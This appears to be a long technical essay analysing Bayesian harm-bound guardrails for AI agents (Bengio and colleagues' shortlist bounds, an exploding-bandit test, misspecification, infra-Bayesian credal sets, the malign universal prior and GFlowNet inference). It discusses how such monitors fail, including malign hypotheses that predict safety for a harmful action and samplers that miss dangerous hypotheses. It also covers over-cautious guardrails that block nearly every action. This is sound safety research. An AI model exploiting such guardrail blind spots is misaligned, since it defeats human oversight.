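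The paper shows that the limit can't be improved in general by constructing a case with two hypotheses, where the first observation is either 0 or 1. The true hypothesis gives 1 a 5% chance, and its rival makes it certain. Both treat every later observation as the toss of a fair coin. One time in 20, the first observation is a 1, and the posterior of the truth drops to roughly a twentieth of its prior if that prior was small. It stays there permanently because no later observation favours either hypothesis. An agent might meet evidence like this if it had one informative experience early on and nothing relevant afterwards.

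### A shortlist of plausible hypotheses

Since the true hypothesis's posterior probably stays above a known fraction of its prior, a cautious guardrail can check every hypothesis above that level. Bengio and colleagues do this with a shortlist. They rank the hypotheses from highest to lowest posterior and choose α between 0 and 1. A hypothesis goes on the shortlist if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest risk of the action under any shortlisted hypothesis.

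At the treatment plant, the posteriors are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the running totals are 0.90, 0.98 and 1.00. Dividing each posterior by its running total gives 1, 0.082 and 0.020. The estimate depends heavily on α:

| α | Hypotheses on the shortlist | Estimated risk | Flush allowed at a 5% limit? | Guaranteed confidence with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Sound pipe | 0.001 | Yes | 70% |
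| 0.05 | Sound pipe, worn seal | 0.20 | No | 85% |
| 0.01 | All three | 0.90 | No | 97% |

Proposition 4.5 provides the confidence in the last column, which assumes that each hypothesis had a prior of one third. If α is less than δ × π(τ₀), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

r(τ₀) ≤ the highest r(τ) on the shortlist

The bound holds at every time and for every action. The running total can't exceed 1, so every hypothesis with a posterior of at least α is on the shortlist. By Proposition 4.2, the posterior of the truth stays above α with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ = α/π(τ₀). When it does, the truth stays on the shortlist, so the highest risk on the shortlist is at least the true risk.

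The guarantee covers every action at once with the same confidence, which helps against a planner that looks for weaknesses. If the true model is on the shortlist, the guardrail can't underestimate the risk of any plan, however the planner found it. A guarantee that held separately for each plan with 95% confidence would be much weaker, because a planner that examined a thousand plans could expect to find some for which the guarantee failed. This protection requires exact posteriors, and a learned approximation may contain errors that a planner can find.

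The percentages in the table are probabilities over the data that might be observed. If the drawings are wrong, the chance that the data ever remove that hypothesis from the shortlist is at most 3% when α is 0.01. The same limit applies if the seal has worn out or the pipe is sound. People who disagree about the priors can therefore share one guarantee, provided they agree on a minimum prior for the true hypothesis, such as a third. The posterior predictive depends on the exact priors, because any change in them changes the average.

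The paper also derives a simpler limit, Proposition 4.3, which uses no shortlist. It divides the largest product of posterior and risk by δ × π(τ₀). For the flush at 90% confidence, the simpler limit is 0.018/0.033, or 0.54, compared with 0.20 using the shortlist. At 95% confidence it is 1.08, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1, while the shortlist gives 0.90.

### What the condition on α costs

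The guarantee requires α to be less than δ × π(τ₀), but nobody knows π(τ₀) because nobody knows which hypothesis is true. Choosing α therefore means choosing which hypotheses to cover, and for a given δ these are only the ones with a prior above α/δ.

With three hypotheses, this matters little. But under the cautious scientist's prior, a program of L bits gets a weight of only about 2^−L. Even if δ is 5% and α is one in a million, the guarantee covers only truths with a prior above 0.00002. Under this rule, those are programs of at most 15 bits, which is less than the 16 bits needed to store two letters of ordinary text.

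If the true model takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior is near 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a description of a hospital or a city would surely take far more bits. For the shortlist to include the true model with 95% confidence, α must be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. The shortlist is always finite, but even if one hypothesis had a posterior of 90%, the only general limit on its length would be about 10³⁰¹ entries. No computer could check them individually, so a working system would have to search for the most pessimistic one. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the shortlist is much more difficult than approximating the posterior.

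Even with a perfect search, there is a second problem, which the paper lists first among its open questions. Simple hypotheses that fit all the data, however much there is, may still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, we could add to the true hypothesis the exception that flushing pipe 7 today poisons the water supply. The exception takes fewer than 500 bits to write down, and the new hypothesis fits every past observation as well as the truth does, so its posterior is at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ times that of the truth. If the truth has a posterior of one half, that is still far larger than the α that the theorem requires. The new hypothesis therefore goes on the shortlist, and the guardrail blocks the flush.

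Someone could write an equally short exception for nearly any action, including shutting down the plant or doing nothing. A guardrail that satisfied the condition when the true model is complicated would therefore block nearly every action. More data wouldn't help, because the exceptions concern actions the agent has not yet tried, and the required α depends on the prior.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by treating the posterior after a long period of training as a new prior and applying the theorem from then on, because Bayesian updating gives the same result in one stage or several. If training has raised the probability of the true hypothesis to 1%, an α just under 0.0005 is small enough for 95% confidence, and exceptions of several hundred bits are excluded from the list. But the developers would have to know that the probability has reached 1%, which is hard to establish without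 knowing which hypothesis is true. The i.i.d. theorem implies that it will eventually reach that level, but not when.

If the class of hypotheses is broad, then, setting α low enough for the guarantee to hold gives the developers a guardrail that permits almost nothing. If they set α higher, they have to rely on a judgement that the true hypothesis is among the leading candidates. That judgement may be reasonable, but Proposition 4.5 doesn't support it. *Can a cautious predictor make a capable agent safe?* discusses possible remedies for overcaution.

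### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in a game small enough that the posteriors can be calculated exactly. In this *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine, an agent repeatedly chooses one of 10 arms and receives a random reward. Each arm has a list of ten digits, each 0 or 1, that the agent can see. There is also a single hidden list of ten digits, and an arm's average reward is the number of positions in which both lists have a 1. The actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1.

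There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each is a hypothesis with a prior probability of 1/1,024. The agent updates its posterior after every reward and tends to choose the arms it expects to give the highest reward.

The machine explodes and the episode ends if a single reward exceeds a fixed level. Otherwise, the episode lasts until the guardrail rejects all ten arms, up to a maximum of 25 steps. The explosion rule is meant to imitate a situation in which the quantity users want to maximise, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

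At each step, the guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a threshold C. The researchers compared four ways to estimate it:

- The "cheating" guardrail uses the true hidden list, so it shows what perfect knowledge would achieve.
- The posterior predictive guardrail averages over all 1,024 lists.
- The Proposition 3.3 guardrail uses the list with the largest product of posterior and risk, even though the data are not i.i.d. and some of the lists can imply identical rewards.
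- The Proposition 4.5 guardrail uses the highest risk on the shortlist for a given α.

The experiment recorded explosions and total reward over 10,000 episodes for different values of C and α. At small values of C, the cheating guardrail had almost no explosions and the posterior predictive guardrail had none. At larger values, both often failed, and the posterior predictive guardrail generally earned less reward than the cheating one.

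When α was close to 1, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. Rejecting fewer arms increased the reward up to a point, but with C at 0.1, the highest values of α began to reduce it because so many episodes ended early. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions but little reward, even when C was fairly high. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as cautious as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low α.

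How much a lax guardrail helps the agent depends on how the explosion level is set. In the August 2024 version of the experiment, Bengio and colleagues set it at the average reward of the best arm in each episode, so that this arm exploded half the time. Agents with lax guardrails then earned little reward because they usually died early. In the published version, the level is an average over many randomly generated machines, and taking some risk increases the agent's reward.

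The theorem guarantees a confidence above zero only when α is below 1/1,024, which is less than 0.1% of the range from 0 to 1. The true list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so the guaranteed confidence is 1 − 1,024 × α. This is about 90% when α is 0.0001 and falls to zero when α reaches 1/1,024. Results at higher values of α show how a plausible rule of thumb performs, but they do not test the guarantee.

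When α is below 1/1,024, the guardrail is extremely strict at the start of each episode. All 1,024 lists have the same posterior before the first reward, so the shortlist contains all of them, and the guardrail removes any arm that is too dangerous according to even one list. If this removes all ten arms, the episode ends before the agent can gather evidence that any of them is safe enough to use. When α is 0.1, the first shortlist contains only 10 of the lists, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break.

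The researchers also measured how often the shortlist estimate was at least as high as the true risk when the agent chose arms at random, with no rejections or explosions. At larger values of α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. But this result came from the less dangerous actions, and for actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually produced an underestimate. A guardrail's average accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of safety, because its errors may fall mainly on the actions it is meant to stop.

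Simple averaging did about as well as the shortlist at middling values of α, but the game was unusually favorable to averaging. The researchers drew each hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, so when the posterior predictive risk is 5%, the machine explodes about 5% of the time. The argument for checking hypotheses separately is strongest when the prior may be badly wrong, and this experiment always used the right one. A harder test would draw the hidden lists from a different distribution and measure how quickly each guardrail deteriorated.

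### From one action to a whole episode

The cheating guardrail failed at C = 0.1, even though it used the exact risk of each arm, because the risk accumulates from step to step, as it did for the warehouse robot. At 10% per step, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is about 93%.

Keeping the risk of a whole episode below 10% would require a limit of about 0.4% per step. For a service whose agents take ten million actions a day, keeping the daily risk below 10% would require a limit of about one in a hundred million per action. The guardrail could then approve an action only if its risk was within that limit under every hypothesis on the shortlist.

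Controlling the rate of harm per action doesn't solve this either. *G-CARB* (2026) proves that the harm rate can stay below a chosen limit in every permitted run of actions while the share of episodes with harm is far above that limit. For example, an agent might take 100 actions per episode and, in half of its episodes, delete a database with the last one. At most 1% of the actions in any episode would be harmful, but 50% of episodes would include harm.

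*G-CARB* also shows that if the guardrail can't tell the harmful last step from an innocent one that looks the same, it has to prevent the innocent action at least 98% of the time to cut the share of harmful episodes from 50% to 1%. To avoid this, the guardrail has to keep evidence from earlier in the episode that distinguishes the two cases.

Developers could instead define H as harm at any time during the deployment. Each hypothesis would then have to predict the agent's later actions as well as the effects of the current one, which would make r(τ) much harder to calculate. In the 2026 safety argument for Scientist AI, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use two limits. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than abstaining, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than the first limit allows. The second limit applies to the risk that remains over the whole guarded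 deployment.

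## What happens to the bound if none of the system's hypotheses is true?

The harm bounds depend on realizability, the assumption that one of the system's hypotheses is true. Statisticians call the failure of this assumption *misspecification*. The system can still calculate a posterior, and its guardrail still produces risk estimates, but the theorems no longer connect those estimates to the real risk.

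### Why the truth is often missing

An AI system is much smaller than the world it has to predict. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the world would need an astronomical number of states. A class of hypotheses that included the exact laws of physics would also be too large for the system to use, because the physical world involves far more computation than the system can perform.

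The system is also part of that world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who anticipate how an autonomous car will behave. To predict those drivers exactly, the car would need a hypothesis that covers both its own behaviour and their expectations of it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues explicitly require realizability for Scientist AI. The system's hypotheses are causal models written in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length. They argue that this combination can express every known scientific model because, by the Church–Turing thesis, a computer program can carry out any step-by-step procedure. They also reduce the problem of self-reference by treating each answer the system releases as an intervention from outside. A hypothesis then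 has to predict how the world would react to each possible answer, but not which answer the system will compute.

This is a reasonable case that a true hypothesis could be written down. But known scientific models are approximations, and a neural network can use only the hypotheses it can represent and its training can find. For a hospital or a city, it seems safer to assume that all of those hypotheses are false.

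### Where the posterior goes instead

Posterior probabilities add up to one even if every hypothesis is false. With independent observations from one fixed distribution, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest *relative entropy* to the truth. If the truth gives probability p(z) to an observation z, and a hypothesis gives it q(z), the relative entropy is

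D = Σ p(z) × ln(p(z)/q(z))

This is how far the hypothesis's log-likelihood falls below that of the truth, on average, per observation. It is zero only if the two assign the same probability to every observation.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the system's only hypotheses are 50% and 80%. Relative to the true probability, the 50% hypothesis loses an average of 0.020 in log-likelihood per toss and the 80% hypothesis loses 0.105, so the log-odds shift towards 50% by about 0.085 per toss. If the odds start even, they are typically about 4,700 to 1 in favour of 50% after 100 tosses. The system then assigns almost all its probability to a false hypothesis because the other one fits worse.

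The system's beliefs also concentrate on the closest hypothesis only under further conditions. An infinite class may have no closest member, only a series of better and better approximations. Two hypotheses can also be equally close, and then more data can make the predictions worse. Suppose a coin is fair, and the system has two hypotheses with equal priors, that the probability of heads is 75% and that it is 25%. The system first predicts heads with 50% probability, which is correct. Each head then triples the odds in favour of the 75% hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80, so the odds are about 3⁸⁰ to 1 in favour of one of the two false hypotheses. If the tosses continue, the system will eventually become just as certain of the other one.

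### Good predictions and a missing danger

In the coin example, the system at least gets evidence about what it is predicting. Suppose instead that a water-treatment plant has two filters, which the staff have always cleaned on different days. The filters share a bypass pipe that none of the system's hypotheses includes, and cleaning both filters at once would send untreated water through the pipe half the time. An alarm goes off on 2% of days. The system starts with three hypotheses with equal priors and observes 20 alarms in 1,000 days.

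| | Chance of an alarm per day | Posterior | Risk of cleaning both filters at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 1% | 0.02 | 0 |
| Hypothesis B | 2% | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hypothesis C | 4% | Below 0.01 | 0 |
| Truth | 2% | Not considered | 0.5 |

Hypothesis B predicts ordinary days perfectly, and its posterior will approach 1. The system now proposes to clean both filters at once. The posterior predictive risk is zero, and so is the largest product of posterior and risk. The shortlist also gives zero for any α, as would taking the highest risk under any hypothesis. A cautious rule can only choose among the system's hypotheses, none of which includes the pipe. Testing the system's predictions on ordinary days wouldn't reveal the problem either.

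*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note on the harm bounds, argues that the realizability assumption is circular, because checking it in an open-ended setting means checking that the system's world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. The filters support this argument. But the note's claim that the guarantee fails completely under misspecification is too strong.

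The shortlist bound can still hold when every hypothesis is false, if one of them is close enough about the data and pessimistic enough about harm. Suppose a false hypothesis never underestimates the risk of an action, and the probability it gives to the whole record of observations is always at least 1/K of the true probability. By the argument from Ville's inequality, its posterior then stays above δ × its prior / K with probability at least 1 − δ. If α is below that level, the hypothesis stays on the shortlist and the bound holds.

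However, K can grow exponentially with the number of observations. If the hypothesis gives each observation a probability 0.1% too low, K is about 22,000 after 10,000 observations and above 10⁴⁰⁰ after a million. A slightly wrong hypothesis can therefore support the guarantee for only a limited time.

A hypothesis can therefore be left off the shortlist because it predicts common events badly, even if it is accurate about the rare events that matter to a guardrail. Suppose hypothesis C did include the bypass pipe and put the risk at 0.5. Its posterior after 1,000 days would still be only about 0.002, because its alarm rate is wrong, so a shortlist with α = 0.01 would leave it out.

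Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest a possible way around this, but leave it as an open problem. People facing a risky decision come up with partial explanations of what could go wrong, without explaining everything else. If researchers could derive bounds from such explanations, they wouldn't have to judge a hypothesis about the pipe by how well it predicts alarms, and no single hypothesis would have to be right about the whole world.

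### Hypotheses that nobody can list

The proofs also assume that the class of hypotheses is *countable*, meaning that its members can be put in a numbered list. Computer programs are countable, but the possible alarm rates between 0 and 1 are not, because any list would leave some out.

This matters because a smooth prior over all rates gives each exact rate a probability of zero. The shortlist bound requires α to be below δ × π(τ₀), which is then zero, so no α meets the requirement. The proof for independent observations fails in a different way. Doob's theorem shows that the posterior converges to the truth except for a set of possible truths with a total prior probability of zero. If the class of hypotheses is countable, a hypothesis with a positive prior can't belong to that set. If the class is uncountable, every individual hypothesis might have a prior of zero, so the theorem doesn't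 rule out that the truth is one of the exceptions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say that establishing which truths the posterior converges to is a delicate problem, and they cite work by David Freedman and Persi Diaconis.

Most of the useful results for uncountable classes give a weaker guarantee, that the posterior concentrates near the truth. The clearest case is a smooth family described by a few numbers, such as the alarm rate. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, the posterior then approaches a bell curve around the true value, with a width inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. For a true rate of 2%, the standard deviation is about 0.44 percentage points after 1,000 days and 0.044 after 100,000.

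Engineers could also make the class countable by considering only rates in steps of 0.1 percentage points. If the true rate were 2.04%, every hypothesis would be false, but it would typically take about 250,000 days of data for the true rate to become 2.7 times as likely as the nearest hypothesis, 2.0%. This kind of misspecification is harmless for most purposes. The missing pipe is much worse, because a hypothesis can be arbitrarily close to the truth about the alarms and still be completely wrong about cleaning both filters.

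### Replacing a distribution with a set

The main proposed repair is to allow hypotheses that give probabilities for some things and leave others open. A hypothesis about the plant might give the alarm a 2% chance on ordinary days and allow any outcome when both filters are offline. This hypothesis is true even though it doesn't mention the pipe.

Formally, each action has its own set of probability distributions, called a credal set. The system evaluates an action by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set. The set for cleaning both filters includes a distribution under which contamination is certain, so the guardrail blocks the action. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has developed this approach into a theory of learning called *infra-Bayesianism*.

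Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent can learn with such hypotheses. In each round, the agent chooses an action, the environment picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows for that action, and the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1. The environment's choice can change from round to round and can depend on the agent's earlier actions.

The *maximin value* of a hypothesis is the highest average reward that the agent could guarantee itself if it knew that hypothesis to be true. *Regret* is how far the agent's total reward falls short of that value over all rounds. When each round is an episode of H steps, with S possible states and A possible actions, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm keeps the regret over T episodes to about

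H × √(S³ × A × T)

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore falls in proportion to 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many episodes. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since a vague one and a precise one may both allow what the environment does. The agent eventually does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, so including vague hypotheses doesn't condemn it to permanent timidity.

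This improves on realizability because it doesn't require a complete and exact description of the world. But, as with the warehouse robot's credal set, one of the sets still has to contain the truth, and if the engineers allowed for every possibility, the guardrail would block every action. So someone still has to judge which parts of the world the system models accurately.

Low regret also doesn't guarantee safety. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, a disaster in one round adds at most 1 to the regret. A regret of √T over a million rounds therefore allows about a thousand disasters, and the agent may cause some of them while it learns which actions are bad. The theory suits problems where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

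Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and they leave open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve regret that grows only with √T. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which studies a simpler problem without states, also leaves efficient implementation open. That paper's upper bound holds only on average, and one that holds with high probability would be more useful for a safety case.

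### Learning without abandoning a good plan

Updating a set of distributions is more complicated than updating one. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and an agent has to name red or black. The agent wins if it names the ball's colour or if the ball is yellow.

Before the draw, naming black wins with probability 60/90 whatever the proportions, while naming red might win with probability only 30/90, if there are no yellow balls. The cautious plan is to name black. Now suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and looks at the worst case again, black might have no chance, because all 60 unknown balls might be yellow. Red has at least one chance in three. The agent therefore abandons its plan and names red instead, although it always knew it might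 learn this.

Infra-Bayesianism prevents the reversal by keeping track of the value in the cases that the observation has ruled out. Aryal and colleagues write the score of a plan under one distribution as

λ × (expected value in the remaining cases) + b

where λ is the weight of those cases and b is the value in the excluded ones. With y yellow balls, b is y/90. Naming red scores 30/90 + y/90, and naming black scores (60 − y)/90 + y/90. The worst cases are still one third and two thirds, so the agent sticks to black.

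Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept learning agent of this kind. It combines weighted hypotheses with unweighted sets, and behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent when there are no sets. In a test where there was no justified way to assign probabilities to part of the uncertainty, it had a lower worst-case regret than the standard learning agents they compared it with. But it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between decisions, which are much simpler than the problems in a treatment plant.

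### A class rich enough to contain adversaries

Another possible remedy is to consider so many hypotheses that the truth is almost certain to be among them. The *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, includes every computer program and gives shorter programs more weight, as Bengio's cautious scientist does. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior may be "malign", and Mark Xu expanded his argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

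The argument is that a short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve there. Some of them might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then control a part of their universe that a short program would output as its predictions. To gain influence, they would match our data for as long as necessary, then give a false prediction when a decision mattered to them. The program would fit all the evidence until then, so we would have no evidence against it before making that decision.

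The weight of such a program depends on its length. An honest program has to describe the laws of physics and then pick out one data stream in the universe, such as the output of a particular camera, which may take many bits. The beings can choose an output location that is easy to describe and work out for themselves which data streams matter. Either program could be the shorter one, and if it is shorter by 10 bits, it gets 1,024 times as much weight as the other.

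Critics reply that the beings wouldn't know which of countless data streams to imitate. Dividing their efforts among the possibilities would lower their weight about as much as picking out the camera lowers the honest program's. Defenders of the argument answer that the beings can concentrate on the few streams that guide important decisions. The disagreement is hard to settle because the weights depend on program lengths that nobody can calculate.

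The blog post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection, questioning whether the beings could understand the prior well enough to control it with less computing power than people need to use it. A commenter agrees that a malign program would have to be more efficient than the predictor that contains it, but thinks such differences in efficiency are common, since algorithms for the same problem vary enormously. A real predictor could not run simulated universes anyway, so the more practical worry is that a rich class might contain a hypothesis that needs less computation but has the same pattern of reliable predictions followed by a harmful one.

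How much damage this would do depends on how the guardrail combines its hypotheses. Suppose malign hypotheses have 99% of the posterior probability and assign an action zero risk, while the true hypothesis has 1% and assigns it a 50% risk. Averaging gives a risk of 0.5%, which might be low enough for the guardrail to allow the action. The shortlist rule would block the action if the true hypothesis were on the list, but keeping a complicated true hypothesis there requires an α so small that the guardrail blocks nearly everything. Malign hypotheses could also make the guardrail block harmless actions by predicting harm from them.

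Bengio, Richardson and colleagues respond to a related worry about Scientist AI by arguing that a posterior can include models of malicious agents without becoming a malicious agent itself, because updating on a fixed set of data doesn't give it a goal for its outputs to serve. If a malicious-agent explanation came to dominate the posterior, people could discover it by asking the system to explain the data. The guardrail would also become more cautious, because a model that correctly describes a malicious agent predicts the harm that the agent will do. They treat malign behaviour hidden in the trained network as an error in approximating the posterior, and address it with a separate argument about training.

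The point about caution is convincing when the hypothesis describes a malicious agent in our world, such as a hacker. It doesn't answer Christiano's case, in which the agents are outside our world and choose the hypothesis's predictions, including its predictions of harm, so the hypothesis would predict that the critical action was safe. People might still notice such a hypothesis by asking for explanations, unless the agents also controlled the explanations.

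Scientist AI's restrictions on its hypotheses give it some protection. Its hypotheses are causal models rather than arbitrary programs that print predictions, and each future event must follow a causal mechanism that also applied to some past event. A hypothesis therefore can't simply switch to a new rule on a chosen date. But a single unchanging mechanism can still behave normally in every situation in the data and differently in one that first occurs after deployment.

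## Can the required probabilities be computed accurately enough?

The harm bounds assume exact posteriors, which nobody can calculate for a rich class of hypotheses. Comparing two hypotheses is easy, because we only have to multiply each one's prior by its likelihood. But turning these products into probabilities requires dividing them by their sum over every hypothesis. The exploding bandit had 1,024 possible hidden lists, so a computer could add up all the products. With lists of 100 binary digits, there would be about 10³⁰ products to add. If the hypotheses are written in ordinary language, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ explanations of 20 words.

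Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, describe the same problem inside a language model. The model can easily score a complete text that consists of a question X, some reasoning Z and an answer Y. The posterior probability of the reasoning is

p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y)

where the sum covers every possible piece of reasoning Z′. The model writes from left to right, so it can't easily sample reasoning that fits an answer it hasn't reached yet.

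### Sampling explanations instead of listing them

Monte Carlo methods avoid calculating the sum by drawing samples. The standard version, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from one hypothesis, proposes a change, and accepts or rejects it using the ratio of the two hypotheses' products. The sum cancels out of this ratio. If the chain runs long enough, it visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability.

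That may take far too long. If two good explanations differ in a dozen words and every text in between is nonsense, the chain can stay near one of them for millions of steps. It also must restart for each new question, which is a serious drawback for a guardrail that has to check every action.

*Amortised inference* does most of this work in advance by training a neural network to answer such questions quickly. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) gives a simple version. Let R(x, y) be the risk of action x under hypothesis y. Developers draw many hypotheses from the posterior and train a network Ŝ to minimise the average of

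(Ŝ(x) − R(x, y))²

The mean minimizes average squared error, so a perfectly trained network would return the posterior predictive risk of x in a single step. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) trained one network to handle many different statistical models. The network's approximations were competitive with those of a standard Monte Carlo sampler and took much less computation at run time. But each approximation is a bell curve, which has only one peak, so it can't represent two rival explanations.

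The squared-error method also needs hypotheses drawn from the posterior as training data, and drawing them was the original problem. *Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, address this by learning to generate hypotheses using only their scores. According to *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026), researchers introduced GFlowNets in 2021 as a form of trial-and-error training designed to produce varied results, and soon applied them to designing molecules and inferring causal structures.

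### How a GFlowNet learns

Suppose an alarm goes off at the water-treatment plant, and the network writes an explanation by listing faults one at a time. The *reward* of each explanation is its prior probability times its likelihood.

| Explanation | Reward R | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| No fault (false alarm) | 0.06 | 60% |
| Pump failure | 0.03 | 30% |
| Pump failure, power cut | 0.01 | 10% |

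The network starts with an empty list and repeatedly chooses to stop or add a fault. To match the posterior, it should stop immediately 60% of the time and add "pump failure" 40% of the time. After "pump failure", it should stop 75% of the time and add "power cut" 25% of the time. It then produces "pump failure" alone with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, and "pump failure" with "power cut" with probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

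The network can learn these choices without knowing that the rewards add up to 0.10. Let s be a list and t a longer list that begins with s. If the network samples correctly, then

R(s) × q(s to t) × q(stop at t) = R(t) × q(stop at s)

where q(s to t) is the probability that the network extends s to t. For "pump failure" and the longer list with the power cut, the left side is 0.03 × 0.25 × 1 and the right side is 0.01 × 0.75. Both equal 0.0075.

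An untrained network might stop or add "power cut" with equal probability. The left side would then be 0.015 and the right side 0.005. Training minimises the squared logarithm of their ratio, which makes the network add "power cut" less often. When the two sides are equal for every pair of lists, the network generates each explanation with probability proportional to its reward.

Ordinary reward-maximising training would teach the network to answer "false alarm" every time, since that explanation has the highest reward. This would be dangerous in a guardrail, because the explanation with a 10% posterior may be the one that predicts a disaster. The Explainer in Scientist AI therefore has to propose less probable explanations too.

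### What the experiments measured

Hu and colleagues tested the method on language models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the simplest experiment, they asked a model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The model strongly favoured some numbers, both before and after training with PPO, a standard reward-maximising method. GFlowNet training reduced the relative entropy between the model's distribution and the uniform one from 3.37 to about 0.0001, roughly what 512,000 draws from a perfectly uniform source would give.

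They also trained a model to solve addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. The training problems contained three or four numbers. The table gives the percentage of new problems that the model solved.

| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked examples | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
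| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO produced high-reward sequences that weren't valid uses of the calculator. GFlowNet training did not always do better than the alternatives, however. When the model had to tell whether a film review was subjective, GFlowNet training gave 71.4% accuracy with ten labelled examples, against 64.3% for imitation, but imitation was slightly ahead with 50 examples.

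The random-number result is the most relevant to a guardrail because it compares the sampled probabilities with the correct ones. But the correct distribution was known and had only about a hundred values. The arithmetic results show that varied reasoning helps a model find right answers, but they don't show that each piece of reasoning appeared with the right probability. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves a model's inference but not its knowledge, so it doesn't fix false beliefs or badly judged probabilities.

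Later work has made the approach practical for much larger models. *FlowRL* (2025) trains reasoning models to match a distribution of rewards, so that they don't settle on a single way of solving a problem. *GFlowRL* (2026) removes an auxiliary network that can make such training unstable. Its method worked on models with up to 235 billion parameters, where *FlowRL*'s failed to converge. A 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, within 25 points of OpenAI's o3-mini. These results remove one doubt about scale, but a programming rating doesn't measure the accuracy of a posterior.

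### Errors that good average results can hide

Bengio's hope that more computing power would tighten the safety bounds has a mathematical basis. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) states that, in one common kind of amortised inference, the network's answer approaches the true posterior as the number of simulated training examples grows without limit, provided that the network is flexible enough and gets its best training score by giving the true probabilities. As with the harm bound for independent observations, developers can't tell from this result when they have done enough.

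The network may also be inaccurate on real data even if its average error in training was small. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) studies samplers that combine several learned steps. Real data may lead such a sampler into conditions where those steps are inaccurate. The paper also proves that tiny errors in the individual steps can add up to a badly wrong posterior.

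For example, suppose that two groups of hypotheses, A and B, each have a posterior of 50%, and that a correct sampler moves from either group to the other with probability one in a million per step. A learned sampler moves from A to B at the correct rate but from B to A with probability nine in a million. The error at each step is tiny, but in the long run the sampler spends 90% of its time in A instead of 50%.

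Developers can check a sampler by calculating the exact prior and likelihood of each hypothesis it draws and using them to correct the hypotheses' weights. *Physics-Guided Recursive Self-Improvement of Amortized Bayesian Inference Across Physics* (2026) does this for 36 real observations in several fields of physics, using networks trained on simulations. But this check can't detect a group of plausible hypotheses that the sampler never draws. For example, all the draws could omit the bypass pipe and still agree perfectly with one another.

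GFlowNets are vulnerable to this because they learn only from the explanations that appear in training. Hu and colleagues widened the search by mixing the network's current samples with more varied ones and stored past samples, but they list exploration as an open problem. *GFlowPO* (2026), which uses a GFlowNet to find good prompts for language models, notes that such training can concentrate on a fairly narrow region at a time.

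### What an error of 0.001 does to a guardrail

Suppose a guardrail should allow only actions with a risk below one in a million, and its estimates may be wrong by up to 0.001. An estimate of zero could mean a true risk of 0.001, which is a thousand times the limit. If the guardrail added 0.001 to every estimate to allow for this error, it would block every action.

An error of 0.001 in the estimated risk would be harmless if the guardrail's limit were 10%. If the limit is one in a million, the estimate must be accurate as a ratio, for example to within a factor of two. Ordinary training does little to produce this accuracy. If a network puts the risk at one in a million when it is really one in a thousand, the mistake adds only about a millionth to the average squared error. A logarithmic score penalises the mistake more heavily, by about 0.006 per case. But if only one training case in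 10,000 is like this, the mistake raises the average score by less than a millionth, so training may never correct it.

Sampling hypotheses at run time is also too imprecise. Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior of one in 10,000 and predicts certain disaster. It alone raises the posterior predictive risk to a hundred times the one-in-a-million limit. Even a perfect sampler has a 37% chance of missing it in 10,000 draws. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that such hypotheses have a total posterior below one in a million would take about three million draws without finding one, for every action.

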